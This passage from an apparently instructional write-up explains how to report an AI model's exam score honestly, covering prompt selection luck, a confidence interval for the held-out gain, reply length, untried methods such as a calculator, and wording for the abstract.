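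| Computing | 6,120 answers, 21.5 million tokens, about $110; average reply 2,100 tokens with the generic prompt and 2,300 with the tailored one | Whether longer reasoning could explain the gain, and what a repeat would cost |
| Failures read | All 61 answers marked wrong in the first tailored run: 34 wrong method, 15 arithmetic, 7 misread question, 5 correct but missed by the marking program. The assistant fixed the program and re-marked all 3,000 final answers; the scores above include this | Whether the remaining errors look like the model's or the test's |
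| Not tried | Calculator or code, lecture notes, worked examples, high reasoning effort, majority vote, automatic prompt search | Where a higher score might come from |

These lines are most useful when read together. The tailored prompt led the generic one by 7.5 points on the practice questions and 5.0 on the exam. If the 12 tailored prompts had been no better than the generic one, the highest-scoring of them would still have led by about four points on 80 practice questions by chance. This estimate assumes that the difference between prompts varied from question to question about as much in practice as on the exam. From the practice result alone, a reader could not have told whether luck accounted for more than half of the lead.

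The held-out gain doesn't have that problem, and a reader can recalculate its margin from the table:

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{300}} = 0.034$$

The true gain is probably between about 1.6 and 8.4 points. Replies to the tailored prompt were about 10% longer on average, so a little of the gain may come from extra reasoning. Comparing the two prompts at equal reply length would show whether it does.

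Fifteen of the listed failures were arithmetic errors. A calculator, which students could use in this exam, might have prevented most of them and added up to five points. The teaching assistant therefore can't make METR's declaration that no easy improvement is known, and 79.4% is likely to understate what the model would score under the students' conditions. Readers outside the team couldn't have known this without the lines on failures and untried methods.

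Reading the 61 answers at five minutes each would take about five hours, nearly as long as writing the prompts. A team with less time could read a random 20 and report that number instead.

Few readers reach the table, so the abstract should also state the test conditions: "Model X (14 August 2026 version, medium reasoning, no calculator) scored 74.4% with one generic prompt and 79.4% with the best of 12 course-specific prompts, chosen on separate practice questions after six hours of work."
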